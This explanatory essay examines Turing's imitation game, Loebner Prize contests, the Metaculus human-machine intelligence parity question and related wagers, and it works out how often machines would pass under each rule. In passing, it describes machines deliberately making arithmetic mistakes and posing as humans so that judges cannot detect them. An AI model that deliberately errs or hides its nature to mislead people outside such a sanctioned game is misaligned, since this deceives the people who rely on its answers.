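# Human-Machine Intelligence Parity and Adversarial Tests of AI Progress

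## What is a parity test, and what makes it adversarial?

In a parity test, people compare a machine directly with human participants, and the machine counts as their equal if it meets a standard the organisers set in advance. The idea goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a guessing game for thinking about machine intelligence. Forecasters have since used such tests to give "human-level" artificial intelligence (AI) a definition precise enough to bet on. A parity test is adversarial when the questioners choose questions to make the machine fail or to expose it as a machine.

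At the 2006 Loebner Prize in London, a contest for chat programs that ran from 1991 to 2019, each judge typed to two unseen partners, one human and one program. Joan, that year's winning program, correctly answered one judge that two plus two is four and that a triangle has 180 degrees. The judge then asked whether a triangle could have more than 180. A person might have said no, or might have remembered that a triangle drawn on a globe does. Joan's reply, in the transcript printed with MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006), was "Probably not. You can change your opinion, but not your constitution." The judge objected that this was not a matter of opinion, and Joan answered that a five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut. Joan would have earned full marks on a list of questions like the first two, but its replies to the follow-up revealed that it was a program.

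### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing wanted to avoid arguing over the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because a Gallup poll could then settle the question, which he thought absurd. The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who is the judge. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is which. A tries to make the judge get it wrong. B tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although A can just as easily insist that he is the woman. The players communicate only in typed text, so the judge can't hear or see the other two. Turing considered appearance irrelevant and saw no use in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

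A machine then takes A's part. Turing's replacement question is whether the judge will now "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. Passing therefore depends on comparing two error rates, and the rate for the man and woman has to come from an experiment with people. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Their judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, so a machine would have had to mislead judges in more than half of its own games to pass.

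The best-known numbers in Turing's paper come from a prediction. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Nothing in the passage makes this a condition for passing, but many people have read it as one. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011), an account of taking part in the Loebner Prize, treats fooling 30 per cent of the judges as the mark to beat. Temtsin and colleagues trace the reported success of the chatbot Eugene Goostman, at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, to the same misreading. They also note that in 1952 Turing expected it to be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. Unless he had become much more pessimistic since writing the paper two years earlier, he can hardly have counted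 the level of play he predicted for about 2000 as a pass.

### The parts of a parity test

Turing left parts of his test unspecified, so anyone who stages a parity test has to decide four things: the human foils (the people with whom the judge compares the machine), how questions are chosen, the pass rule, and the limits on time and tools. The first Loebner contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, shows how much each choice can matter. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the contest, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994).

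The organisers found their foils through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. One of them, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare, and three of the ten judges mistook her for a computer. At least one did so because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Each judge ranked the participants from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people. The rankings decided the prize. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two of each kind, but equipment failures then left exactly two human foils in play, so a judge who followed the instructions could not call a person a computer without also calling a computer a person. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the programs' successes.

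The organisers also cut each conversation from a planned length of about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the press's deadlines. Judging from the programs of 2009, Christian thought that machines would easily win a five-second test and humans would easily win a five-hour one. If he was right, the result can depend on how long the test lasts. Tools matter too, since a person with a calculator or a search engine is a different opponent from a person without one.

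The limits on questioning caused the most trouble. The rules confined each conversation to one topic and forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub's winning program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense could pass as whimsy, and five judges classed it as human. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

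The 1991 contest had foils, judges and a scoring rule, but it was barely adversarial. An adversarial test needs judges who want to expose the machine and are free to try. Later contests dropped the fixed topics, but judges still varied in how much they wanted to expose the machine. Christian read old transcripts and sorted the judges into small-talkers and interrogators. The interrogators opened with word problems, spatial puzzles and deliberate misspellings, which programmers found very hard to prepare for. The small-talkers chatted as they might with a stranger on a plane, and a programmer can anticipate much of that.

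### Seeming human and doing as well as humans

A machine passes an imitation test if judges take it for a human. Turing's game is one such test, and people commonly call its descendants Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. A program passed if judges could not reliably tell it from the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, exceeded that standard, with judges choosing it over the real person in 73 per cent of its games.

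A machine passes a performance test by answering or working as well as the humans do, even if everyone knows which participant it is. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, posed such a test on the forecasting site Metaculus. To pass, a machine must outscore at least two of three graduate students on an exam that expert interviewers have designed to favour the students.

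Both kinds of test can be adversarial, but they reward different things, most clearly when it comes to knowledge. Turing imagined a player who is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. He explained later in the paper that a machine in the imitation game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen had GPT-4.5 play a 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge". Clay lost three votes in Boston because she knew Shakespeare so well, though the same knowledge would have earned her marks on an exam. An imitation test can therefore penalise a machine for being better than people. Turing called this objection to his game "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play satisfactorily anyway.

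### Fixed benchmarks and live judges

Researchers mostly measure AI systems with fixed benchmarks instead, which are lists of questions, set in advance, that every system answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them and compare the scores. But benchmark creators often publish their questions, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so a model's training data may include the questions and their answers. If so, its score partly reflects memory. Jones and Bergen worry about this, and also that models learn shortcuts that happen to work on a particular set of questions. They give these concerns as a reason for returning to Turing's format, which they describe as "flexible, interactive, and adversarial".

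A live judge can ask follow-up questions. Turing compared his game to a viva voce, an oral examination that universities use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that likens someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner says a winter's day would scan. The candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the examiner then brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day. Nobody could have listed all these questions beforehand, because each depends on the answer before it.

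The judge need not be especially cunning for this to work. Christian recounts a conversation from the 1997 Loebner contest in which a program called Catherine talked convincingly about the Clintons and the Whitewater affair, the subject its programmers had prepared. While signing off, the judge asked whether Catherine needed some water before the next round. The program had no prepared reply and produced gibberish.

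Live judging also has drawbacks. Every conversation is different, which makes it hard to compare systems or results from different years, and the results depend heavily on the judge. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, where judges could raise any topic, 61 per cent of games included small talk, while only 12 per cent included any test of knowledge or reasoning. A fixed list of hard questions can probe a system more thoroughly than a polite judge does. The case for the live format depends on judges looking for weaknesses and pursuing them.

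### Turning an idea into a forecasting question

Parity tests are also used on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where members publish probabilities for future events. A forecast is only worth scoring if people can agree afterwards on what happened, so every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how it comes out. Volunteer moderators review submitted questions using Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*. They check, among other things, that all dates are absolute and that only the site's administrators or an outside third party decide how a question resolves.

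Vague wording is the usual difficulty. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, might announce the move, then get permission to test its cars, and only much later carry a paying customer, and the question does not specify which of these counts as expanding. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what counted as "regularly" selling or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to refine the terms before anyone could settle the bet.

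"Human-level AI" is much vaguer than "restaurant". *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a term with too many meanings to use as it stands. An author who still wants to ask about it will look for a single observable event that can stand in for the idea. An exam works well because it takes place on a known date, in front of witnesses, and ends in a score. Anthony's question has this form, and so does Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which depends on the outcome of one staged contest that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on.

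The drawback is that the event may not match the idea it was meant to capture. The same guide for forecasters lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss what its author wanted to know. Adding conditions does not always help. A contributor to *Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that spelling out every corner case sometimes makes a question worse. The contributor generally agrees that the spirit of a question should win when it conflicts with the letter, but finds that principle too loosely specified to settle much. Chess is the standard example of a mismatch between event and idea. It had served as a proxy for thinking until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. After that, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls, chess mattered much less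 in discussions of intelligence.

People who distrust any single contest prefer a general-capability definition, which measures human level by performance across a broad range of abilities or tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is harder to judge whether a system meets this kind of definition, partly because AI systems tend to be jagged, meaning far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025, they agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Like the arbiter of the cultured-meat bet, the panel will have to decide what the words mean.

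## What does the human-machine intelligence parity question ask?

The parity question avoids that argument over words by describing an exam. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and three graduate students over two hours. The students come from physics, mathematics and computer science, one from each, at universities that a recognised list ranks in the top 25 for research. The interviewers design the questions to favour the students. Everyone may use the internet but may not consult another person, and a disinterested third party marks the answers blind. The question resolves "yes" if the machine outscores at least two of the three students on such an exam before 2040.

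Metaculus opened the question on 1 December 2016 and lists its author only as Anthony. He is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz and one of the founders of Metaculus (Future of Life Institute, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*, 2017). Aguirre seems to have distinguished parity from seeming human. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), he asked forecasters how much computing power human-level intelligence requires, and listed three separate ways it might have arrived by 2075: a full emulation of a brain, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, and a computer system that achieves "human intelligence parity".

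### What each condition does

The marks depend only on the answers, so the machine need not seem human. It earns marks for instant, perfect arithmetic, which would reveal it as a machine in Turing's game.

The interviewers communicate electronically, by "text, image, spoken word, or other means". The exam therefore involves no physical presence or manual work, but the interviewers can use more than typed text to look for the machine's weaknesses. For example, if they suspect that a machine reads diagrams badly, they can fill the exam with diagrams.

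Somebody other than the interviewers has to choose the students, or the interviewers could recruit people whose specialities they knew and write questions to match. The interviewers still know the three fields, so they can tailor questions to what a physics student is likely to know, but not to what a particular student knows. Each student will know far more than the average adult about one field, and may remember little of the other two.

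Asking everyone the same questions makes the scores comparable, but it weakens the follow-up, which was the main attraction of a live judge. The interviewers would have to put any follow-up to all four participants, and it would make no sense to those who had answered differently. They can still choose later questions based on how the test is going. Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts for play money, has a copy of the question with an earlier deadline, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*. Its author added that the experts may think up new questions during the test. If the machine did badly on a diagram in the first twenty minutes, they could then give everybody more diagrams. Anthony's wording, a series of questions "of their choosing over a period of two hours", seems to permit this, though it doesn't say so explicitly.

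If an outsider marks the answers without knowing which are the machine's, the people who want the machine to lose don't decide whether it has lost. The marker may still recognise the machine's answers, because they could be unusually long, polished or quick to arrive. This matters little for numerical answers but more for written explanations.

Under the pass rule, a tie with a student does not count as outscoring them. The machine can lose to one student, even by a wide margin, and still pass, so a machine exactly as good as the students would pass about half the time.

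A machine also needs to succeed only once, however many times it has failed before. The question resolves "yes" if a machine wins on "such a test", and Anthony set no limit on how many tests people may hold. If a machine has a one-in-ten chance of passing each exam and ten groups each hold one, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, assuming the results are independent.

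### A worked exam

Suppose the interviewers set 30 questions, ten in each field. Each student gets 8 right in their own field and 3 in each of the others, for a total of 14. The machine gets 5 right in each field, for a total of 15. It outscores all three students and passes, although each student beat it in their own field.

If the machine had missed one more question, it would have tied with all three students at 14, outscored nobody and failed.

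The result also depends on which questions the interviewers include. Nothing in the wording obliges them to give the three fields equal weight, and with the same participants they could set quite different exams:

| Exam | Physics student | Maths student | Computer science student | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions in each field | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | Passes, beating all three |
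| 10 in physics, 10 in maths | 11 | 11 | 6 | 10 | Fails, beating one |
| 10 in physics only | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Passes, beating two |
| 30 everyday reasoning traps | 27 | 27 | 27 | 20 | Fails, beating none |

The interviewers turn the machine's pass into a fail by dropping the computer science questions. The computer science student then does terribly, but the other two finish ahead of the machine. If the interviewers ask only about physics, the machine passes again, because the physics student wins easily but the machine beats the other two. Interviewers who understood the pass rule would look for questions that at least two of the students can answer.

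The last row shows another way of doing that. An everyday reasoning trap is a question whose obvious answer is wrong. An old, easy example is how long two trays of biscuits take to bake together if one tray takes forty minutes. No field gives a student an advantage on such questions, so all three students do well. The machine gets two-thirds of them right and still fails by a wide margin. The same machine beat everyone on the first exam, and both exams fit Anthony's description.

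### What the internet changes

These scores assume that nobody looks anything up. On the specialist exam, searching would help the students most in the fields they don't know. If it gave each student two more correct answers in each unfamiliar field and none in their own, each would score 8 + 5 + 5, or 18. A machine that gained nothing from searching would then fail with its 15.

But the machine can search too. One extra correct answer per field would bring it to 18, a tie, which counts as a fail, while two per field would bring it to 21, a clear win. It is hard to say in general whether the machine or the humans gain more from searching. A language model has already absorbed a lot of reference material, so it may have less to look up. But 30 questions in two hours leaves four minutes for each, which is not long for a physicist to find and understand an unfamiliar theorem in computer science.

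Interviewers could try to write questions that searching doesn't help with. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, required that no question be answerable by a quick online search, according to SciTechDaily. Its questions included translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and identifying tiny anatomical structures in birds. Such questions would be a poor choice here because none of the three students could answer them either. Anthony's exam needs questions that searching doesn't help with but that someone with a scientific education could answer.

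Internet access would change scores on the traps less. The students already score 27 out of 30, so they have little to gain, and the answer to a newly written trap will not be on a web page. The interviewers would have to write their own traps, because the machine could look up explanations of famous riddles, and its score might then rise from 20 to near the students' 27.

The internet rule has a larger problem, which probably looked minor in 2016. Anthony barred the participants from consulting additional humans and assumed that the machine under test would not be available online, but he did not bar them from consulting other AI systems. A student today could paste every question into a public chatbot. If the chatbot was about as good as the machine in the worked exam, each student could score 5 in each unfamiliar field by copying its answers, score 8 in their own field, and beat the machine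 by 18 to 15. The Manifold version closes this gap by ruling out other AI systems. It still allows tools that use AI in the background, such as ordinary search results, but the test's administrator is supposed to try to remove any AI-written answers at the top of the page.

### What the wording leaves open

Anthony did not say which subjects the interviewers may ask about. The choice of students suggests a science exam, but he called it a "generalized intelligence test" and left the questions to the interviewers, so trick questions about everyday situations seem to be allowed. A literal reading also allows much stranger tasks, such as asking each participant to balance a spoon on a cup and send a photograph. That would certainly favour the students, though most people would say it tests whether a participant has hands, not intelligence. How far interviewers may go in favouring the students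 is the biggest uncertainty in the question, because the difficulty of the exam depends on it.

It is also unclear whether the interviewers may practise on the machine beforehand. In the worked exam they found traps that the machine failed a third of the time. With a week's access they could try several hundred, keep the ones it got wrong, and bring its score down much further. Without access they would have to guess from their experience with other systems. The developers might also prepare, for instance by training the machine on questions from earlier exams, and Anthony didn't rule that out either.

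The two hours limit how long the interviewers can ask questions, but nothing limits how much computing the machine can use. A developer could run a thousand copies of a model on every question, at whatever cost, and submit the most common answer, while each student has four minutes and works alone. Anthony wrote of a "machine system", which could mean a single model or many cooperating programs. The Manifold author's added rule against consulting other AI systems would then require somebody to decide where one system ends and another begins.

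The outside marker scores the answers, but Anthony assigned nobody to confirm that the interviewers were experts, that they really tried to favour the students, or that an exam with slightly different arrangements still counts as "such a test". A later Metaculus question about artificial general intelligence is more explicit about this. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces its criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with questions "designed to advantage human participants", a phrase much like Anthony's. A single pass is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" test will do if Metaculus' administrators consider it well designed. The administrators would presumably decide the parity question too, but its criteria include no standard for judging the test's design.

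Finally, perhaps nobody will hold the exam. Anthony begins by asking readers to assume that such a test will take place before 2040. If none does, one could argue that the answer is "no", because no machine passed, or that the question is void, because its assumption was false. The Manifold author wrote a rule for this case. The market resolves "yes" if a machine passes before 2030, and "no" if a state-of-the-art system takes the test in 2029 and fails. Otherwise it resolves to the author's degree of belief that an existing system could pass. The author promised not to trade in the market. The rule guarantees an outcome, but traders may be forecasting one person's opinion rather than an exam result.

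### Is the bar high or low?

Some people consider Anthony's criteria very demanding, while others think they are nearly met. *taboo human level intelligence*, a LessWrong post, recommends dropping the phrase "human-level intelligence". One commenter on the post quoted the criteria in full and called them "a pretty high bar". The commenter, a physics graduate of a top-25 research university, was "not at all confident" of passing.

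That doubt seems reasonable. To pass, a person would have to outscore two of the three graduate students, all from strong departments, and even a fourth student from the same departments would pass only about half the time. Most adults would have almost no chance on a science exam. Another commenter had always taken "human-level" to mean the level of the median or perhaps the mean person, and a third took it to mean roughly the 10th percentile and up on the task being discussed. By either standard, Anthony's students set the level far too high.

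A Manifold user who had just bet on "yes" took the opposite view, remarking that language models are "already basically expert-level" at answering at least some types of exam questions. There is good evidence for this on some exams. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, and that eighteen months later the best reasoning models were outperforming PhD-level experts.

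Both can be right, because the exam is much harder for a typical scientist than for a machine with broad knowledge. The physics graduate knows one field well. If they scored like the physics student in the worked exam, they would get 14, tie with everyone and fail. A language model learns from text in all three fields, and it needs only a moderate score in each to beat three specialists.

The advantage clause remains in dispute. GPQA's questions are difficult, but nobody chose them to favour three particular kinds of student over a machine. If Anthony's interviewers set an ordinary hard exam in three sciences, the low reading is correct and current systems would very probably pass. If they spent weeks looking for things that students can do and machines can't, a good GPQA score would be weak evidence of how those systems would do. The writer of another Metaculus question, about sudden jumps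 in AI progress, thought that the parity question "did a good job operationalising" the idea. That is fair for the pass rule, which anyone can apply to a set of marks, but harder to defend for the advantage clause, because two honest teams of interviewers could set exams that gave opposite results.

### Could the students still win?

Nobody appears to have held the exam. The Metaculus question was still open in November 2025, and no known report since then describes a test under its rules. The exam would need only seven people (three interviewers, three students and a marker) besides those organising it and running the machine, but the question doesn't make anyone responsible for arranging it.

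Any answer to whether the students would win in 2026 can therefore only be a judgement, and results in mathematics are the best guide to one part of it. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit.

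A system that can solve such problems may still fail on easier ones, but the result suggests that the interviewers can't protect the students by making the mathematics harder. Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, yet many graduate students would struggle to finish one or two of them in two hours, so harder problems would probably lower the students' scores before they lowered the machine's. The interviewers would need problems that a student can finish in a few minutes and the machine can't, and those are probably rare in mathematics by now. This is a serious loss for the interviewers, because mathematics is the subject the three students most naturally share. A physicist and a computer scientist could both hope to score on calculus, linear algebra and probability.

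Specialised practical knowledge is not a very promising alternative. A physics student who has spent a year repairing a certain kind of vacuum pump might be able to answer a question about why one keeps failing, which the machine might well get wrong. But the other two students would get it wrong too, and the machine can lose to the physicist and still reach parity.

That leaves questions that almost any educated person can answer. These might involve judging a cluttered photograph, imagining how an object looks from behind, following awkward spoken instructions, or noticing that a familiar-looking puzzle has changed in one detail. The students' training would hardly matter, and the exam would be close to the case in the last row of the table. For the machine to fail, the interviewers would need enough of these questions to outweigh everything else they asked. They would be much more likely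 to find them if they could try the machine beforehand, but Anthony did not settle whether they could.

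## How do other adversarial tests set the bar?

Most other adversarial tests of human-level AI are imitation tests, so judges can identify a machine by its strengths as well as its weaknesses. This can make them harder than Anthony's exam, depending on who the judges are, how many of them the machine must convince, and how many attempts it gets.

### A prize and a wager

The Loebner contest gave a bronze medal each year to the most humanlike program, however poor it was. The silver medal, worth $25,000, was for a program that could deceive its judges, and nobody ever won it. The blog post *David Levy Winner of 2009 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) quotes the rules for the following year. A program had to fool at least half the judges, and more of them than any rival program did, in a contest with at least four judges and at least four human foils. The post also quotes a 2009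 judge who had recognised the humans partly by their typing errors and corrections.

By 2018, according to the LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the final had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. Shieber reports that the organisers of the first contest recruited judges through the same newspaper advertisement as the foils. But for the 2011 contest, University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* lists a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, a specialist in knowledge representation and two technology journalists as judges.

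The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor involves fewer people and much longer conversations. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview four participants, one computer and three human foils, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for 24 hours in total. The participants may invent life stories. Each judge then labels every participant human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

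Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes both a vote and a ranking before the end of 2029. It passes the vote if at least two judges call it human. It passes the ranking if its median rank, the middle of the three it receives, equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

The bet's rules define a "human" as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer, so a foil can't consult a chatbot. Anthony left that possibility open fourteen years later. Under the rules, the foils should also be strangers to the judges. Otherwise a judge could ask a friend what they ate together last week, and no machine could answer, however intelligent.

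*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. In its test, one AI model tries to pass as another, and a copy of the second model is the judge. If all copies of the second model share a password, the judge can identify the impostor just by asking for it.

The wager's rules do little to make the judges adversarial. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, picks the judges "using its best judgment". The judges don't need to know anything about AI. The committee writes their instructions and could tell them to try to expose the computer, but the published rules don't require it to.

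### Judges who know how AI fails

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which defines the three adjectives in its title. The test is long if the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if the judges and foils all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the foils to show that they are human.

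Expert foils may matter almost as much as expert judges. A foil who knows that chatbots write smoothly about everything can be curt or return to a joke from an hour earlier, while an uninformed foil might give careful, complete answers and look like a machine.

Barnett wanted a test that would be extremely hard to pass without wide knowledge, common sense, skill at deception and reasoning at least as good as a human's, according to the description quoted in Manifold's *AGI When?* His pass rule is much more lenient than that suggests, because it requires only that at least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils. With five foils, the machine passes if at least half the judges rank it above at least one of them. Barnett left the numbers of judges and foils to whoever runs the test.

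### Adding other tasks

Two more Metaculus questions combine a Turing test with tasks that have fixed marks. The easier one is about a "weakly general" AI system, and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its original wording. A single system must "reliably" pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal. It must also do three other things:

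- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' administrators later explained that they take the first condition to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

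Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets harder tasks. Its two-hour Turing test, whose wording echoes Anthony's, allows images and audio as well as text. The other tasks appear, in an older wording, in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, average 90 per cent on a large collection of exam questions with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

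Both questions require a "unified" system, so a developer can't bundle four unconnected programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions for weakly general AI because it is the only adversarial one. But for both questions, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria can be enough, even if nobody has staged a Turing test.

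*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" based on work instead of imitation. Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, objected that fooling Loebner judges had depended on simulating human typing errors, perhaps more than on intelligence. In his test, a judge designs several days of remote work for a participant, either a computer or a skilled professional, who has internet access, a web browser and video calls. For example, the participant might train for a call centre job and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

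Developers can't prepare for the specific job, because the judge doesn't reveal it in advance. But Ng doesn't ask the judge to choose work that favours people, so his test is less adversarial than Anthony's exam. He also doesn't say how many judges, professionals or jobs to use, or how to score the work.

| Test | Task | Length | Judges | Human foils | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity question (2016) | Exam, same questions for everyone | 2 hours | 3 expert interviewers, plus an outside marker | 3 graduate students | Outscore at least 2 students |
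| Loebner silver medal (2010 rules) | Typed chat with a machine and a person | 25 minutes a round | At least 4 | At least 4 | Fool at least half the judges, and more than any rival program |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager (2002) | Typed chat | 2 hours per interview | 3 | 3 | Fool at least 2 judges, and equal or beat the median rank of at least 2 foils |
| Barnett's Turing test (2022) | Conversation in any medium | At least 2 hours | AI experts, number open | AI experts, number open | At least half the judges rate the machine above at least 20% of foils |
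| Weakly general AI (2020) | Loebner-type chat, pronoun puzzles, school maths, video game | As Loebner for the chat | As Loebner | As Loebner | "Reliably" pass the chat and reach three fixed marks |
| General AI (2020) | Chat with images and audio, model car, exam questions, programming | 2 hours for the chat | Number open | Number open | Pass the chat once and succeed at three other tasks |
| Turing-AGI Test (2026) | Remote work of the judge's design | Several days | Number open | Skilled professionals, number open | Do the work as well as a skilled human |

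### How often would an equal machine pass?

One way to compare the pass rules is to calculate the chance of passing for a machine that is exactly as good as the foils, or that no judge can distinguish from them. Only luck decides whether such a machine passes. The calculations below also assume that the judges reach their verdicts independently.

A machine that has reached parity would still fail the parity exam in about half of single sittings, because it must come first or second among four equals to pass.

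A machine indistinguishable from a person would have an 11/16, or 69 per cent, chance of meeting the Loebner requirement to fool half of four judges. Each judge decides which of two contestants, one machine and one person, is the human, so the verdict would be equivalent to a coin toss. Of the 16 equally likely sets of verdicts, one has no judge fooled, four have exactly one fooled, and the other 11 have at least two fooled.

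With five judges the machine needs three votes, and its chance drops to 50 per cent. With six judges it still needs only three, and its chance goes back up to 66 per cent. Yet a contest with five judges doesn't demand more intelligence than one with four or six. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the underlying problem, which is that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance.

A judge can also vote for the machine for reasons that have little to do with the machine. The programmer of Suzette, the 2010 bronze medallist, wrote on Slashdot as skwilcox that the program had confused a judge into voting for it over a human, "or should I say he confused himself". On a panel of four, one more confused judge would have given the program half the votes.

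The wager's ranking rule resembles the parity question's rule, except that ties help the machine. Suppose the judges give these ranks, where 4 is the most human:

| Participant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine ties with B and beats C, so it passes. If it had to beat two foils outright, as in Anthony's exam, it would fail. Ties are common because a median rank can take only four values. An indistinguishable machine would pass in 9/16 (56 per cent) of all possible sets of rankings, or 7/16 (44 per cent) if ties counted against it.

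The vote may add nothing to the ranking. If each judge calls only their last-ranked participant a machine, a computer that loses the vote has come last with at least two judges, so its median rank is 1. At most one last place remains, so no foil can have a median that low, and the computer has already failed the ranking. The vote matters only if judges call more than one participant a machine, which the rules seem to allow. If every judge called their bottom two machines, an indistinguishable machine's chance of passing would be 50 per cent instead of 56.

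A larger uncertainty is how to combine the results of trials within a session. Each session of the wager has at least three trials, and the rules give no method for combining them. With three trials, an indistinguishable machine would pass 92 per cent of sessions if it needed one success, 59 per cent if it needed two, and 18 per cent if it needed all three. The committee would have to choose a method before the test, and its choice could affect the result more than anything else in the rules.

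Barnett's rule gives an indistinguishable machine the highest chance of passing, about 93 per cent with five foils and three judges. Each judge has a one-in-six chance of ranking the machine last, and it passes if at least two judges rank someone else last.

The number of foils also affects the machine's chance of passing. The machine must beat at least 20 per cent of the foils, which means one out of five but two out of six, because 20 per cent of six is 1.2. Adding the sixth foil cuts its chance from 93 to 80 per cent. With only one foil, the machine must beat that person according to two judges out of three, and its chance is 50 per cent.

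Some rules are so strict that people would often fail them. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2022) considered a test in which judges talk to one participant at a time and a machine passes only if no judge identifies it. A real person whom each judge would recognise as human nine times in ten would get past ten judges only 35 per cent of the time. Walsh thought such criteria might be "a little too tough" and suggested that convincing 90 per cent of judges could be acceptable. The same person would then pass about 74 per cent of the time.

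### How often would a worse machine pass?

Under Barnett's rule, a machine that nobody can distinguish from a human will nearly always pass, as it should, but some machines that judges can distinguish will also pass.

Suppose there are five foils and ten judges, and each judge ranks the machine as the least human participant half the time. That is three times the rate expected from guessing, which is one in six. But the machine passes if at least five judges put someone else last, which happens about 62 per cent of the time. Adding judges barely lowers its chance of passing, because its typical result is exactly at the threshold. With a hundred judges, it would still pass 54 per cent of the time.

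The wager's ranking rule is harder for a machine like this to pass. If each judge ranked it last half the time and was otherwise equally likely to give it any of the other three places, it would pass about 30 per cent of trials. Under the Loebner rule with four judges, a machine that fools each judge 30 per cent of the time, roughly the rate Turing predicted for the year 2000, would reach half the votes about 35 per cent of the time.

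If marks on the parity exam follow a bell curve, and the machine's marks vary from one exam to another as much as the students' do, a machine whose typical mark is at the 84th percentile of students passes about 80 per cent of sittings, and one at the 16th percentile passes about 20 per cent. A single result is therefore weak evidence of which machine took the exam.

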